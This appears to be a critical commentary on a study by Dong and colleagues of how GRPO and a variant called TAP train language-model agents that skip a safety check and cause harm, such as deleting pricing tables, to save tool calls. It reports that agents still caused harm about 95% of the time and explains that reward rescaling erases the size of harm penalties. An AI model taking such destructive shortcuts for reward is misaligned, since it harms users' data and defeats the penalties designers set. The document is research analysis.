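Ordinary GRPO did poorly partly because of how the researchers designed the tasks. They kept a task only if acting immediately earned more on average than the best safe route. For two of the three models, every request also ended by telling the agent to use as few tool calls as possible. A language model chose the penalties for harm, and the median penalty, 0.70, equals the reward lost by making 14 tool calls. Most companies would surely accept more than 14 tool calls to save irreplaceable data, so the agents may have skipped the check because the penalty for harm was too small.

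Agents trained with penalties eight times as large still caused harm about 95% of the time, even though deleting the pricing tables immediately would then average only 0.25, far below the 0.64 for the careful route. Dong and colleagues trace this to a step in GRPO that divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If 31 attempts earn the same reward and one causes harm, the harmful attempt's rescaled score is −√31, or about −5.6, however large the penalty was. In groups without any harm, the penalty has no effect and training still favours the faster route.

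The training algorithm can discard the ratios between penalties that a designer has carefully set. If one task risks a lost file and another a lost database, both harms can end up with the same rescaled score of −5.6, even if the designer made the second penalty 1,000 times as large.

TAP rescales the rewards too, so it doesn't restore that ratio. It makes the agent avoid the worst outcome in each group more strongly, but the agent still avoids losing the file about as strongly as losing the database. Dong and colleagues describe κ as the user's aversion to risk, yet they set it at 2 for every task. The rescaling also ties κ's effect to the spread of rewards in each group instead of the amount at stake. In a small test with American investment returns from 1927 to 2025, TAP chose Treasury bills, which returned 3.3% a year on average, over shares, which returned 12.2%. Many savers, though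 not all, would choose the shares.

Removing the rescaling from TAP raised the rate of harm for all three models, to nearly 100% for Gemma, because the extra weight on bad outcomes fades as the attempts in a group become more alike. Dong and colleagues did not test an agent that maximises the plain average, without rescaling, under a realistic penalty for harm. That experiment would show whether the averaging or the rescaling does more to make agents skip the check.
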